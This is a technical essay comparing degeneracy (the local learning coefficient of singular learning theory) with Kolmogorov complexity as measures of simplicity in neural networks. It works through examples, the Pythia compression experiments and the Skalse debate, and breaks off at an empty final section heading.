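# When degenerate neural network solutions are not simple programs, and simple programs are not degenerate

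## What degeneracy and program length measure

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that make the formula predict well. Very many settings of the weights usually predict about equally well, and they can be ranked using either of two branches of mathematics. In singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over more than twenty years, a solution is ranked by how freely its weights can move before the predictions get worse. A solution whose weights can move freely is *degenerate*. In algorithmic information theory, the function that the network computes is ranked by the length of the shortest program that computes it. A function with a short program is *simple*.

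People in machine learning often assume that ranking solutions by degeneracy also ranks them by program length, an assumption that the essay *Simple versus Short* criticises as incomplete folklore. To decide whether a network trained to a very degenerate point has learned a short program, we need exact definitions of both quantities, because they are different kinds of number.

### Counting the weights near a solution

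A neural network's architecture (the layers, the wiring, and the nonlinear functions between layers) determines the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting of the weights w to the function the network computes. Classical statistics mostly assumes that this map is one-to-one and that any small change in the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks violate both assumptions because, from any setting of the weights, the weights can move in some directions without changing the function, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*.

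We can measure this freedom using the *excess loss* E(w), which is how much worse the network with weights w predicts than the best possible predictor, averaged over the whole data distribution rather than one training set. At a perfect solution, E is zero. The solution is degenerate if there are directions in which E stays at zero or rises more slowly than quadratically.

Now fix a small tolerance ε and collect all the weights near the solution whose excess loss is below ε. Their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to show that it always shrinks according to the same law:

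V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, a positive rational number. The whole number m is the *multiplicity*, and it equals 1 in the plainest cases, where the logarithm drops out. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so that more weights remain within any very small tolerance. Lower is more degenerate. (At a local minimum where the loss is not the best possible, the same definition works with the loss at that minimum as the zero point.)

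Three cases show how it behaves.

For a single weight w with E = w², the excess loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With E = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10^(−8), the first interval is 0.0002 wide and the second is 0.02 wide, a hundred times wider.

In the third case, the excess loss is the sum of the squares of k of the d weights. The condition E < ε confines those k weights to a ball of radius ε^(1/2), whose volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), and does not constrain the other d − k weights. So λ = k/2. Murfet's example has d = 10 and k = 8, which gives λ = 4.

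If all d weights appear as ordinary squares, λ = d/2, which is the classical case. If some directions are flat and the rest are ordinary squares, λ is half the number of weights that matter. But λ is not an "effective number of parameters" in general, because a weight that appears as w⁴ contributes only half as much as an ordinary weight, even though moving it also makes the predictions worse. *Simple versus Short* makes the same point about neural networks, where λ no longer corresponds to a parameter count.

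The steepness of the loss, or its *sharpness*, changes the constant c but not the exponent λ. For example, the interval where E ≤ ε has length 2·ε^(1/2) for E = w² and 0.2·ε^(1/4) for the much steeper quartic E = 10,000·w⁴. The quartic is more degenerate because its λ is lower, but its interval is longer only when ε is below one in ten thousand. Since λ describes the limit of small ε, it can rank solutions wrongly at the tolerances that matter for a given amount of data.

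### The price in bits, and the price in data

More concretely, λ is the number of extra bits of precision the weights need each time the tolerated loss is halved (for m = 1). Picking out a region that fills a fraction p of a space takes log₂(1/p) bits. Lau and colleagues apply this to the region of low loss. Halving the tolerance shrinks that region's volume by a factor of 2^λ, so picking it out takes λ more bits.

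Each halving of the tolerance ε takes half a bit for E = w² and a quarter of a bit for E = w⁴. Ten halvings, which cut the tolerance by a factor of 1,024, take 5 bits for w², 2.5 for w⁴, and 40 for Murfet's eight squares. If m is larger than 1, the logarithm in the volume law makes the number of bits per halving slightly less than λ, and this number approaches λ as ε shrinks.

The same exponent governs Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior spread over all weights and, after n data points, multiplies the prior at each w by a factor that falls exponentially with n times the loss there. The *free energy* of a region is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight that the region ends up with, and the learner favours regions where it is low. Weights whose excess loss is well above 1/n lose nearly all their posterior weight, while those below 1/n keep most of it. What counts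 is therefore the volume V(1/n), and minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, up to a constant. Adding the loss of the solution itself gives

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

or, to leading order, n times the loss plus λ log n. In the classical case λ = d/2 this is the familiar Bayesian information criterion, with its penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters.

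Whether the posterior favors a more accurate solution or a more degenerate one therefore depends on the amount of data. Suppose a network's best solution has λ = 5, and another region has λ = 4 but a loss higher by 0.001 per data point. With 1,000 data points, the second region's worse fit adds 1 to its free energy, while its lower λ subtracts log 1000, about 6.9. If the constants are equal, this more degenerate region has several hundred times the posterior weight of the best solution. With 20,000 data points, the worse fit adds 20 and the lower λ subtracts only 9.9, so the posterior favors the more accurate solution. The two effects are equal near 9,100 data points. This analysis is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, and does not establish whether gradient descent, the method that trains real networks, follows the same preference.

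*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) relates the free energy to message length. To transmit n data points, a sender first describes a good predictor, then sends the data encoded with that predictor's help. If the architecture can represent the true distribution, there is a code whose total length exceeds the ideal by λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded amount. This sounds much like program length, but the length of a predictor's description depends on the architecture. The sender and receiver both have the architecture before the message starts, and the code gives short descriptions to predictors that take up a lot of volume in it. The paper also compares estimates of λ with how well language models compress.

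Degeneracy depends on the data distribution as well as the architecture. Consider a predictor a·x₁ + b·x₂ for a target that is pure noise around zero, so that the best weights are a = b = 0. If both inputs vary and are uncorrelated, the excess loss is a weighted sum of a² and b², and λ = 1. If x₂ is zero in all the data, b has no effect and λ = 1/2, even though the weights and the formula are the same.

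A less trivial instance comes from factor analysis, a standard statistical model that explains the correlations among p observed quantities by k hidden factors. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, derived its learning coefficient exactly. When the data come from a typical distribution with r factors, r being at most k, they find m = 1 and

λ = [p(k+2) + r(p−k+1)] / 4

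A three-factor model of ten observed quantities has 40 parameters. Its λ is 18.5 if the data contain three factors, 16.5 if they contain two, 14.5 for one and 12.5 for none. A value of λ therefore means little without the data distribution it belongs to.

### The length of the shortest program

Unlike degeneracy, Kolmogorov complexity is defined for an object without reference to a model. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The program is written in the language of a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program.

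A program that prints 01 half a million times needs perhaps a few hundred bits, though its output is a million bits long. If a string of the same length instead records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. This is because there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

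The definition carries over to functions, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. A network that reads ten input bits and answers yes or no computes a function that one can write out as a table of 1,024 answers. The function that simply repeats the first input bit has a very short program. Most of the 2^1,024 possible functions have none much shorter than the table. (For networks with real-valued outputs one has to fix a precision first.)

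No algorithm can compute K in general. Suppose a 10,000-bit program returned K(x) for every string x. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The extended program would be perhaps 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. K can still be bounded from above, because any program that computes f proves that K(f) is at most that program's length. To show that no shorter program exists, one would have to know what all the shorter ones eventually do, including those that show no sign of stopping.

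The choice of machine matters only to a limited extent. If U and V are two universal machines, then

|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ C

where the constant C depends on the two machines and not on f. This is the *invariance theorem*, and its proof is short. Write an interpreter for V in the language of U. Any program for V then becomes a program for U once the interpreter stands in front of it, so K_U(f) exceeds K_V(f) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. How much comfort the theorem gives depends on the size of C, which matters a good deal once the functions are small.

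### A rate and a length

λ is a rate, measured in bits per halving of the tolerance, while K(f) is a length in bits. Both involve bits, which is probably one reason people are tempted to equate them.

By the volume law, when m = 1, specifying a solution to within ε takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c bits. Plotted against the number of times ε is halved, this is a straight line with slope λ and a starting height set by c. If anything here is comparable to a program length, it is presumably the line's whole height at some tolerance, rather than its slope. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights that matter, each contributing an ordinary square to the loss, and we make the loss four times as steep in every one of them. The volume falls by a factor of 2^1,000, so the solution takes 1,000 more bits to specify at every tolerance, but λ remains 500.

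K(f) is a property of a function, however it is computed, while λ is a property of a point in one model's weight space under one data distribution. Many such points can compute the same function, and their λ values can differ. For example, suppose a small network computes f(x) = a·b²·x and the best predictor is the zero function, so that E = a²b⁴ up to a constant factor. The weights (a, b) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute the zero function. Near (0, 1), b is close to 1, so E behaves like a² and λ = 1/2. Near (1, 0), E behaves like b⁴ and λ = 1/4. The zero function therefore has one value of K(f) but more than one value of λ. The natural choice of a single λ for a function is the lowest value among all the weights that compute it, since the most degenerate point dominates the volume as ε goes to zero.

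Lau and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that λ, a priori, measures only how complex a solution is for a particular model to implement, while Kolmogorov complexity measures something inherent in the task.

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates on the weights that has a smooth inverse, although the volume itself changes. K(f) changes by at most a constant when the machine that runs the programs changes. Neither result implies the other, and neither covers a change of architecture.

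λ and K(f) also differ in how much we can find out about them. Exact values of λ are known for a few families of models. For other models, λ is estimated by randomly sampling weights around a solution. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator against the known values for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For an ordinary image classifier, they had no true value to check against, so they relied on comparisons between similar networks. This is weaker evidence than we would like, but even this is missing for K(f), for which we can only find upper bounds.

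### Two rules for computing λ

Most worked examples need only two rules.

The first concerns an excess loss that is a sum of nonnegative terms with no weights in common, such as E = E₁ + E₂. The λ's add, and so do the multiplicities, less one for each extra term, so two terms give m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. This is because E₁ + E₂ is below ε only if both terms are, and is always below ε if both are below ε/2. The volume for the sum is therefore the product of the two separate volumes, up to a constant factor. Multiplying the volumes adds the exponents λ₁ and λ₂, and also the powers m₁ − 1 and m₂ − 1 of the logarithm. Jaudon (2026) proves in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* that the exponents also add in a more general geometric setting ("real log canonical threshold" is the algebraic geometers' name for λ). One example there is x² + y² + z², whose threshold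 of 3/2 matches the value of k/2 for k squares.

The second rule covers products. If E is the square of a product of k separate weights, E = (w₁·w₂·…·w_k)², then λ = 1/2 and m = k at the origin. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the general version for a product of powers, in which λ is one divided by the largest exponent and m is the number of weights with that exponent. Such products arise in networks. For example, a chain of k linear units, each multiplying its input by one weight, computes w₁·w₂·…·w_k·x. If the best predictor is zero, the excess loss is the squared product of the weights times a constant.

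A sum of k squares has λ = k/2, which grows with every weight because all k weights have to be small at once. In a product, only one weight has to be small, so λ stays at 1/2 however many weights are multiplied. Adding weights to the product instead raises the multiplicity m, which increases the volume where E < ε. If every weight ranges from −1 to 1 and the tolerance ε is one in a million, this volume is 0.1% of the range with one weight, about 0.8% of the square with two, and about 3.2% of the cube with three. These fractions differ by a factor of more than thirty even though λ is the same, so it is unwise to drop the multiplicity when the tolerance is not extremely small.

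These rules can be used together. In E = w₁²w₂² + w₃⁴, the first term has λ = 1/2 and m = 2 and the second has λ = 1/4 and m = 1, so the sum has λ = 3/4 and m = 2. The sum of two separate products, E = w₁²w₂² + w₃²w₄², has λ = 1 and m = 3.

Neither calculation refers to program length, so the two rankings could disagree in two ways. First, a degenerate network, with very low λ, could compute a function whose shortest program is hardly shorter than a table of its outputs. Someone who took the low λ as a sign of a simple function would then be wrong. Second, a function with a program of a few lines could require, in a given architecture, weights that have almost no freedom to move, so the solution would not be degenerate. A Bayesian learner could then favour another solution with a slightly worse fit until it had seen a great deal of data.

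## The view that degeneracy tracks simplicity

Some researchers who use singular learning theory expect a very degenerate network to compute a simple function, though no theorem guarantees it. In the debate under his post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse quoted a short statement of this view from an introductory post by Jesse Hoogland: "Complex Singularities ⟺ Fewer Parameters ⟺ Simpler Functions ⟺ Better Generalization".

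A complex singularity is a point with low λ. Fewer weights matter at such a point, a function that needs fewer weights should be simpler, and a simple function that fits the training data is more likely to predict new data well. The second of these claims links degeneracy to program length.

Skalse objected that nothing in the mathematics establishes that link, and he had built a family of polynomials for which it fails. Liam Carroll, who had written another of the posts that Skalse criticised, replied that the polynomials were an unnatural special case, and that λ and Kolmogorov complexity correlate reasonably well for the networks people actually use. He gave the example of a small network in which the posterior puts more probability on a solution with one working node than on a solution with two, but added that he did not know enough about Kolmogorov complexity to say much more. Skalse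 agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, so the two hardly differ on the correlation itself. Where it comes from and how far one can rely on it remain open questions.

### Fewer working parts

A small example shows why the correlation is plausible. Suppose a network has to fit a function of one number x between 0 and 1, and computes

p + q·x + a·max(0, x − t)

The last term is a ReLU unit, which outputs zero until x passes the threshold t and then rises in a straight line. The whole formula is therefore a line that bends at t, where its slope changes by a.

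If the best predictor has a bend, all four weights need specific values. Each adds a squared term to the excess loss, so λ = 2. If the best predictor is a straight line, the network can match it by setting a to zero. The position of the bend then no longer matters, so λ = 3/2. The network can also match the line by setting t well above 1, so that the unit never fires. Both a and t can then vary without changing the loss, so λ = 1. A program for the bent line has to contain four numbers and a program for the straight line only two, so in this example λ and program length are both lower for the straight line.

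A commenter on Skalse's post gave a similar example, in which the bend between two adjacent pieces of a line straightens out. The commenter expects simpler functions to have more of this local freedom in general, and expects conditional statements, loops and the other building blocks of programs to be visible in the geometry of the loss. Another commenter gave an example in which a network with four hidden units learns from data generated by a network with three. The learner can switch off its spare unit in several ways, each of which leaves some weights free. It loses that freedom if the data come from a four-unit network, because it then needs all its units. Both arguments assume that functions with short programs also need few units.

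### Furman's effective programs

Units that never fire, called *dead neurons*, are relevant to a much larger hypothesis. Zach Furman, a co-author of Lau et al., argues in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) that deep learning works because training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data.

His clearest evidence is a small network that learns to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. It trains on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs and soon gets all of those right, but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later, over a few thousand training steps, it learns to get the rest right too. By then its weights carry out a recognisable algorithm that places each number on a circle and adds the angles. A table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, while a program that adds and takes the remainder needs perhaps a few hundred.

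Training never measures program length, so some other difference between the two solutions must affect it. Furman points to degeneracy. A network with dead neurons behaves like a smaller network without them, so a network of fixed size can change its effective size as its weights change. He regards dead neurons as one of "a whole zoo" of degeneracies with similar effects. In the comments he also links simplicity to robustness, saying that if a solution still works after small changes to its weights, then many settings of the weights carry out the same computation, and the solution does not depend on fine-tuning. λ measures this kind of robustness.

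But Furman applies the word "simple" to an "effective program" that sits between the weights and the function. He compares the network to a reconfigurable chip whose configuration files all have the same length, though some produce a trivial circuit and others an elaborate one. A network that had stored the complete addition table and a network that adds angles would compute the same function, but Furman would say that they had learned different programs. K(f) is the same for both, because it depends only on the function. So even if λ ranks effective programs correctly, one still needs an argument that connects the effective program to the shortest program for the same function.

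Furman acknowledges that parts of the hypothesis have not been formalised. Programs are discrete while weights are continuous, so if one gradually changes the weights from a network that contains some subroutine to one that lacks it, the behaviour changes smoothly and there is no natural point at which the program changes. The hypothesis therefore needs a geometric definition of a space of programs, which does not yet exist. It also needs to explain how gradient descent could find simple programs in reasonable time, when the known ways of searching through all programs take exponential time or longer. He thinks neural networks do favour simple functions, and that singular learning theory can eventually explain why, but he explicitly warns against concluding that learning favours simplicity just because it favours low λ.

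### A code that favours degenerate solutions

Urdshals and colleagues provide the most exact link so far between λ and a length in bits. Their theorem gives the *redundancy*, the number of bits by which the message exceeds the ideal length, for the code described earlier. This is called a *two-part code* because the predictor's description comes first and the data second.

A finite message can't distinguish between infinitely many weight values, so the sender and receiver agree in advance on a finite grid of predictors, spaced so that every predictor the architecture can produce lies within ε of one on the grid. The codeword for a grid predictor is log₂(1/p) bits long, where p is the fraction of the weight space that produces predictors within ε of it. Degenerate predictors have a large p, so their codewords are short.

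The remaining choice is how fine to make the grid. Suppose λ = 5, there are n = 10,000 data points, and a slightly wrong predictor adds ε bits per data point. Ignoring constants, a grid with ε = 0.001 takes about 50 bits to specify the predictor and adds 10 bits to the encoding of the data, for a total of 60. A grid ten times coarser takes only 33 bits for the predictor but adds 100 for the data, and one ten times finer takes 66 and adds 1. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, and putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives the theorem's redundancy, which is λ log n to leading order.

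The theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that the network can represent this distribution exactly, and that there are finitely many possible outcomes, each with at least some fixed minimum probability. It also assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region and that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. For the first stage of training, they can treat each long chunk of text as one data point, but they say the framework does not yet explain what models gain from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

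Ordinary compression of a trained network is a further step, for which they give what they call a "less formal argument". Rounding each of d weights to a grid of width h replaces the trained point by a small cell of volume h^d. If the cell has to fit inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε, then h^d can be at most V(ε), and the number of bits needed per weight comes out at about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

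For a fixed architecture and tolerance, a network with twice the λ should need twice as many bits per weight.

### The Pythia experiments

The experiments use Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same text in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues studied models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable after that point.

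For each checkpoint, they estimated λ and measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by 0.5. This is a large rise, which lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 40% on average. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend sharply near that value, and other tolerances gave similar results.

The main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of levels. A checkpoint that needs more levels is less compressible. Over a large range of training steps, the number of levels needed rose nearly linearly with the estimated λ, with R² of 0.98 or more (1 is a perfect line). The fits leave out some checkpoints where the relation was not linear. Results with other kinds of compression and damage were more mixed.

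| Change to the model | Relation to estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of levels tuned to keep the loss low | Nearly straight line over the fitted checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, worse fits |
| Factorization (replacing weight matrices by products of smaller ones) | Mostly the expected direction, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
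| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly the expected direction |
| Random noise of equal size on every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Curves too rugged to compare with λ |

Urdshals and colleagues suspect that the equal-sized noise gave a confusing result because the weights change in size during training. At step 90,000, the quantization method failed on the two smallest models, which have 14 million and 70 million parameters, and the estimated λ of the 14-million-parameter model became implausibly large.

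The high R² is good evidence that the estimates of λ depend on how tightly the loss constrains the weights, but weaker evidence for the formula. Each line is fitted to checkpoints of a single model, and both the estimated λ and the number of levels rise during training. Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate, and the curves look much the same when plotted against the training step instead of λ. A stricter test would compare models at the same step and with the same loss.

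The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of *bits* per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported line is for the number of levels itself. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. A bigger problem is that the formula predicts far too few bits. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds. With λ = 300, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per weight, while any actual rounding scheme uses at least one. The most likely fix is to restore the constant c from the volume law, which the formula drops. But if c accounts for nearly all the bits, it could also be what changes between checkpoints, and c depends on sharpness.

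### How far to trust an estimate of λ

Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so everything above depends on the estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. A sampler wanders around the trained weights, visiting a point with excess loss E with a probability proportional to e^(−nβE), where β is an adjustable "inverse temperature". The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

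For E = w², the sampled weights follow a bell curve and the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2. For E = w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4. Both estimates are correct, and nβ cancels.

In practice the sampler would drift away from the solution, so the method adds a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from the trained weights, which works like a spring. For the Pythia models Urdshals and colleagues set nβ = 30 and γ = 300. We can work out what a perfect sampler would report with these settings when E = s·w², where s is the steepness:

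λ̂ = ½ · s/(s + 5)

The true λ is 1/2 for every s, but the estimate is 0.48 for s = 100, 0.08 for s = 1 and 0.001 for s = 0.01. The estimate barely counts directions in which the loss rises gently, though it should count them in full. It therefore depends on sharpness as well as degeneracy, which may partly explain why models with billions of weights get λ estimates in the hundreds.

Urdshals and colleagues also report that the only theoretically justified setting of β, 1/log n, did not give stable sampling, and that the theorems guaranteeing correct sampling rest on conditions that some neural networks do not meet. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings and hope that the bias is the same for every checkpoint.

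Later work supports their caution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for a single trained model differed by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's settings changed, and that they varied regularly with γ. It concludes that estimates are difficult to compare with theoretical values and can be compared with each other only when the settings are identical. Yet settings vary widely even within one study, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), where γ ranges from 1 to 5 and the sampler's step size varies by a factor of 300 between experiments.

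Sampler settings can be checked on models whose λ is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does this with deep linear networks and keeps the settings that reproduce the known values, but good settings for a linear network may not suit a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses u² and u²v² to test a correction for noisy loss measurements, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact method for computing λ in models with two weights. The latter paper notes that without known values, it is hard to tell whether a sampler has converged. Researchers then rely on judgement, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses a similar sampler for a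 related quantity and bases its settings mainly on plots of the loss during sampling.

No independent group appears to have repeated the Pythia experiments. For now, a rise in λ̂ during one training run is more informative than a difference in λ̂ between two architectures, and the absolute values mean very little.

### From a description of weights to a program

Even with perfect estimates of λ, the theorem's codewords would only specify weights in an architecture that the sender and receiver already share, whereas a program for f has to specify f without being given that architecture.

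The best argument for the view is probably a bound that connects the two. A universal machine can do the receiver's job if its program contains the architecture, the recipe for the grid and the codeword. The shortest program for a grid predictor is therefore at most as long as its codeword plus a constant that covers the architecture and the recipe. A commenter on Skalse's post derives a bound of the same form: K(f) is at most the length of a description of the parameter-function map plus the length of a description of f given that map. If one in a thousand random settings of the weights computes f, picking out f takes about 10 bits beyond the description of the architecture. So if the architecture is simple, a function that fills a large share of weight space must have a short program.

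However, this bound depends on the volume, and λ gives only the rate at which the volume shrinks. With λ = 300 again and a tolerance of about one in a thousand, the part of the codeword that depends on λ is 300 × 10 = 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes. That seems too few to pick out a trained language model from all the other settings of its weights. Either the estimate is far too low or most of the description length comes from the constant c, and in both cases the estimated λ is a poor guide to the total length.

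The bound also holds in only one direction. A function that fills a tiny share of the weight space may still have a short program that the architecture happens to express badly. For example, if a training run is exactly reproducible, any checkpoint can be computed by a program consisting of the training code, the data and the number of the step at which to stop. A step number up to 90,000 takes 17 bits, and for the addition network, a few lines of code generate the data. The network that has memorised its training pairs therefore also has a fairly short program, which runs the training script and stops early. Its λ may be very different from that of the later network, but K(f) does not depend on running time, and neither checkpoint's shortest program can be much longer than the script. A defender of the view could fairly reply that only programs with a reasonable running time should count,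 but that replaces K(f) with another measure.

The Pythia experiments give upper bounds on program length, because a rounded model plus the code that runs it is a program. These bounds are very loose. Even at one bit per weight, the largest model would need 6.9 billion bits, and the experiments don't show how much shorter the shortest program is.

An experiment to test claims about K(f) would need functions whose program lengths are roughly known. One could train the same architecture on functions that a few lines of code can compute and on tables filled in by coin tosses, which almost certainly have no short program, then compare λ̂ at equal loss with identical sampler settings. Repeating this in a second architecture would show whether the ranking stays the same when the parameter-function map changes.

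It would also help to measure description length in a way less tied to one set of weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that transformers have training objectives whose minimisers compress any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, in the limit as the model's resources grow. If λ̂ rose and fell with such an objective across many tasks, Carroll's correlation would have much better support.

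## The view that nothing ties the two together

Skalse accepts that degenerate networks tend to compute simple functions, but he denies that singular learning theory explains why. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he writes of low λ and low complexity that "There is no necessary connection between these two things". He argues that one could design a learning machine in which low λ goes with simple functions and another in which it goes with complicated ones, and that Watanabe's theorems would hold for both.

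The dispute began with a question about prediction rather than program length. Skalse compares a neural network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, to a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points. Both have far more adjustable numbers than data, yet the network predicts new images well, while he expects the polynomial to do badly on new points. The network could also have done badly, since it can often fit the training images together with random labels on the test images. Training must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the data over others, and this preference is called the network's *inductive bias*. (A commenter pointed out that very large polynomial fits can also improve as one adds terms, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems.)

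### A theorem that covers too many machines

The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner comes from its prior over the weights and from the parameter-function map, which turns that prior into a prior over functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and for any map that makes the loss analytic. Some of these maps favour simple functions and others favour complicated ones, so the theorems cannot explain why neural networks favour simple ones. The explanation has to come from some property specific to the maps of neural networks.

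Skalse also says, more strongly, that the theory "abstracts away" from the prior and the map. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the map, the prior and the data distribution, so the theory does take the map into account. He is right about λ, but this doesn't establish a link between low λ and simplicity. Finding out which functions have low λ in a given machine requires examining that machine's map, which the general theorems leave to the user.

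Forré also cited a theorem that the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner after n data points is about λ/n for large n. Skalse calls such results "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". They guarantee good predictions relative to the prior built into the machine, but one still has to show that this prior suits the problems people want to solve.

### Checking the polynomial example

Skalse illustrates the argument with a machine that has 15 weights and computes polynomials of degree four:

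f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1, which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant 1 is intuitively the simplest of them, but Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because there are more directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. In the first version of the post, the powers of x ran the other way:

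f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

A commenter noticed that this gave the constant the most freedom, and Skalse reversed the order.

The post does not calculate λ, but we can with the rules for sums and products. The result shows that the claim about λ is wrong in both versions.

At the single data point, x = 1, every power of x equals 1, so the prediction is θ₁ plus four products. If u is the prediction minus 1 and the noise has a fixed size, E is proportional to u². Raising θ₁ raises u by the same amount, whatever the other 14 weights are, so we can use u as a coordinate in place of θ₁. This change of coordinates is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so it leaves λ unchanged. In the new coordinates, E depends only on u, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution, including those that compute the constant 1 and x⁴. All the solutions lie on one connected surface, so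 we can move the weights from one function to the other without raising the loss.

This test may be unfair, because a loss measured only at x = 1 cannot distinguish the functions. Suppose instead that the inputs take at least five different values, which is enough to determine all five coefficients. E then lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Lin shows that replacing E with that sum does not change λ or m. No weight appears in more than one coefficient, so their contributions to λ add.

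In the corrected version, if the true function is x⁴:

- θ₁ must equal 1, which contributes λ = 1/2 with m = 1.
- The other four coefficients must be zero. They are products of two, three, four and five weights. Each contributes λ = 1/2, and m is 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the point where all these weights are zero.
- In total, λ = 5/2 and m = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 − 4 = 11.

If the true function is the constant 1:

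- The product of five weights must equal 1. None of the five can be zero, so the product behaves like one ordinary weight, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- θ₁ must be zero, which also contributes λ = 1/2 with m = 1.
- The products of two, three and four weights must be zero. Each contributes λ = 1/2, with m equal to 2, 3 and 4 at most.
- In total, λ = 5/2 and m = 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 7.

Each coefficient contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial this machine can compute.

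The mistake probably comes from an informal rule in the post. Skalse describes a network with ten weights and a valley along which the loss stays constant, which leaves nine effective dimensions. He counts only eight where two such valleys cross. But in the simplest crossing, E is w₁²w₂² plus eight ordinary squares, so λ = 1/2 + 8/2 = 9/2, the same as for nine ordinary squares. The weights can move along either valley but not both at once, so the crossing raises m from 1 to 2 without changing λ.

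The multiplicity m does break the tie between the two polynomials. When two points have the same λ, Lin's ordering treats the one with the larger m as having the lower threshold. By that convention, x⁴ is more degenerate than the constant in the corrected version, as Skalse wanted, but less degenerate in the first version.

Suppose we draw each weight uniformly at random from −2 to 2. The table compares how often all five coefficients are within 0.01 of those of x⁴ and of those of the constant 1. It also includes an ordinary polynomial, which has one weight for each coefficient.

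| Machine | λ for both functions | m for 1 | m for x⁴ | Volume near x⁴ divided by volume near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per coefficient | 5/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First version (constant term θ₁) | 5/2 | 11 | 7 | about 1/51 |
| Corrected version (θ₁ multiplies x⁴) | 5/2 | 7 | 11 | about 51 |

The data point (1, 1) is equally probable under both functions, so observing it doesn't change these ratios. The corrected machine still puts about 51 times as much probability near x⁴ as near the constant. This figure depends on the prior and falls to about 5 if the weights range from −10 to 10.

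So the example is wrong about λ, but Skalse was right about which function the corrected machine is biased toward. His general claim doesn't need the example. The two versions satisfy the same theorems and differ only in which product multiplies which power of x, yet they are biased in opposite directions. Using powers of single weights instead of products can also make λ itself lower for the more complicated function.

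### Volume in place of λ

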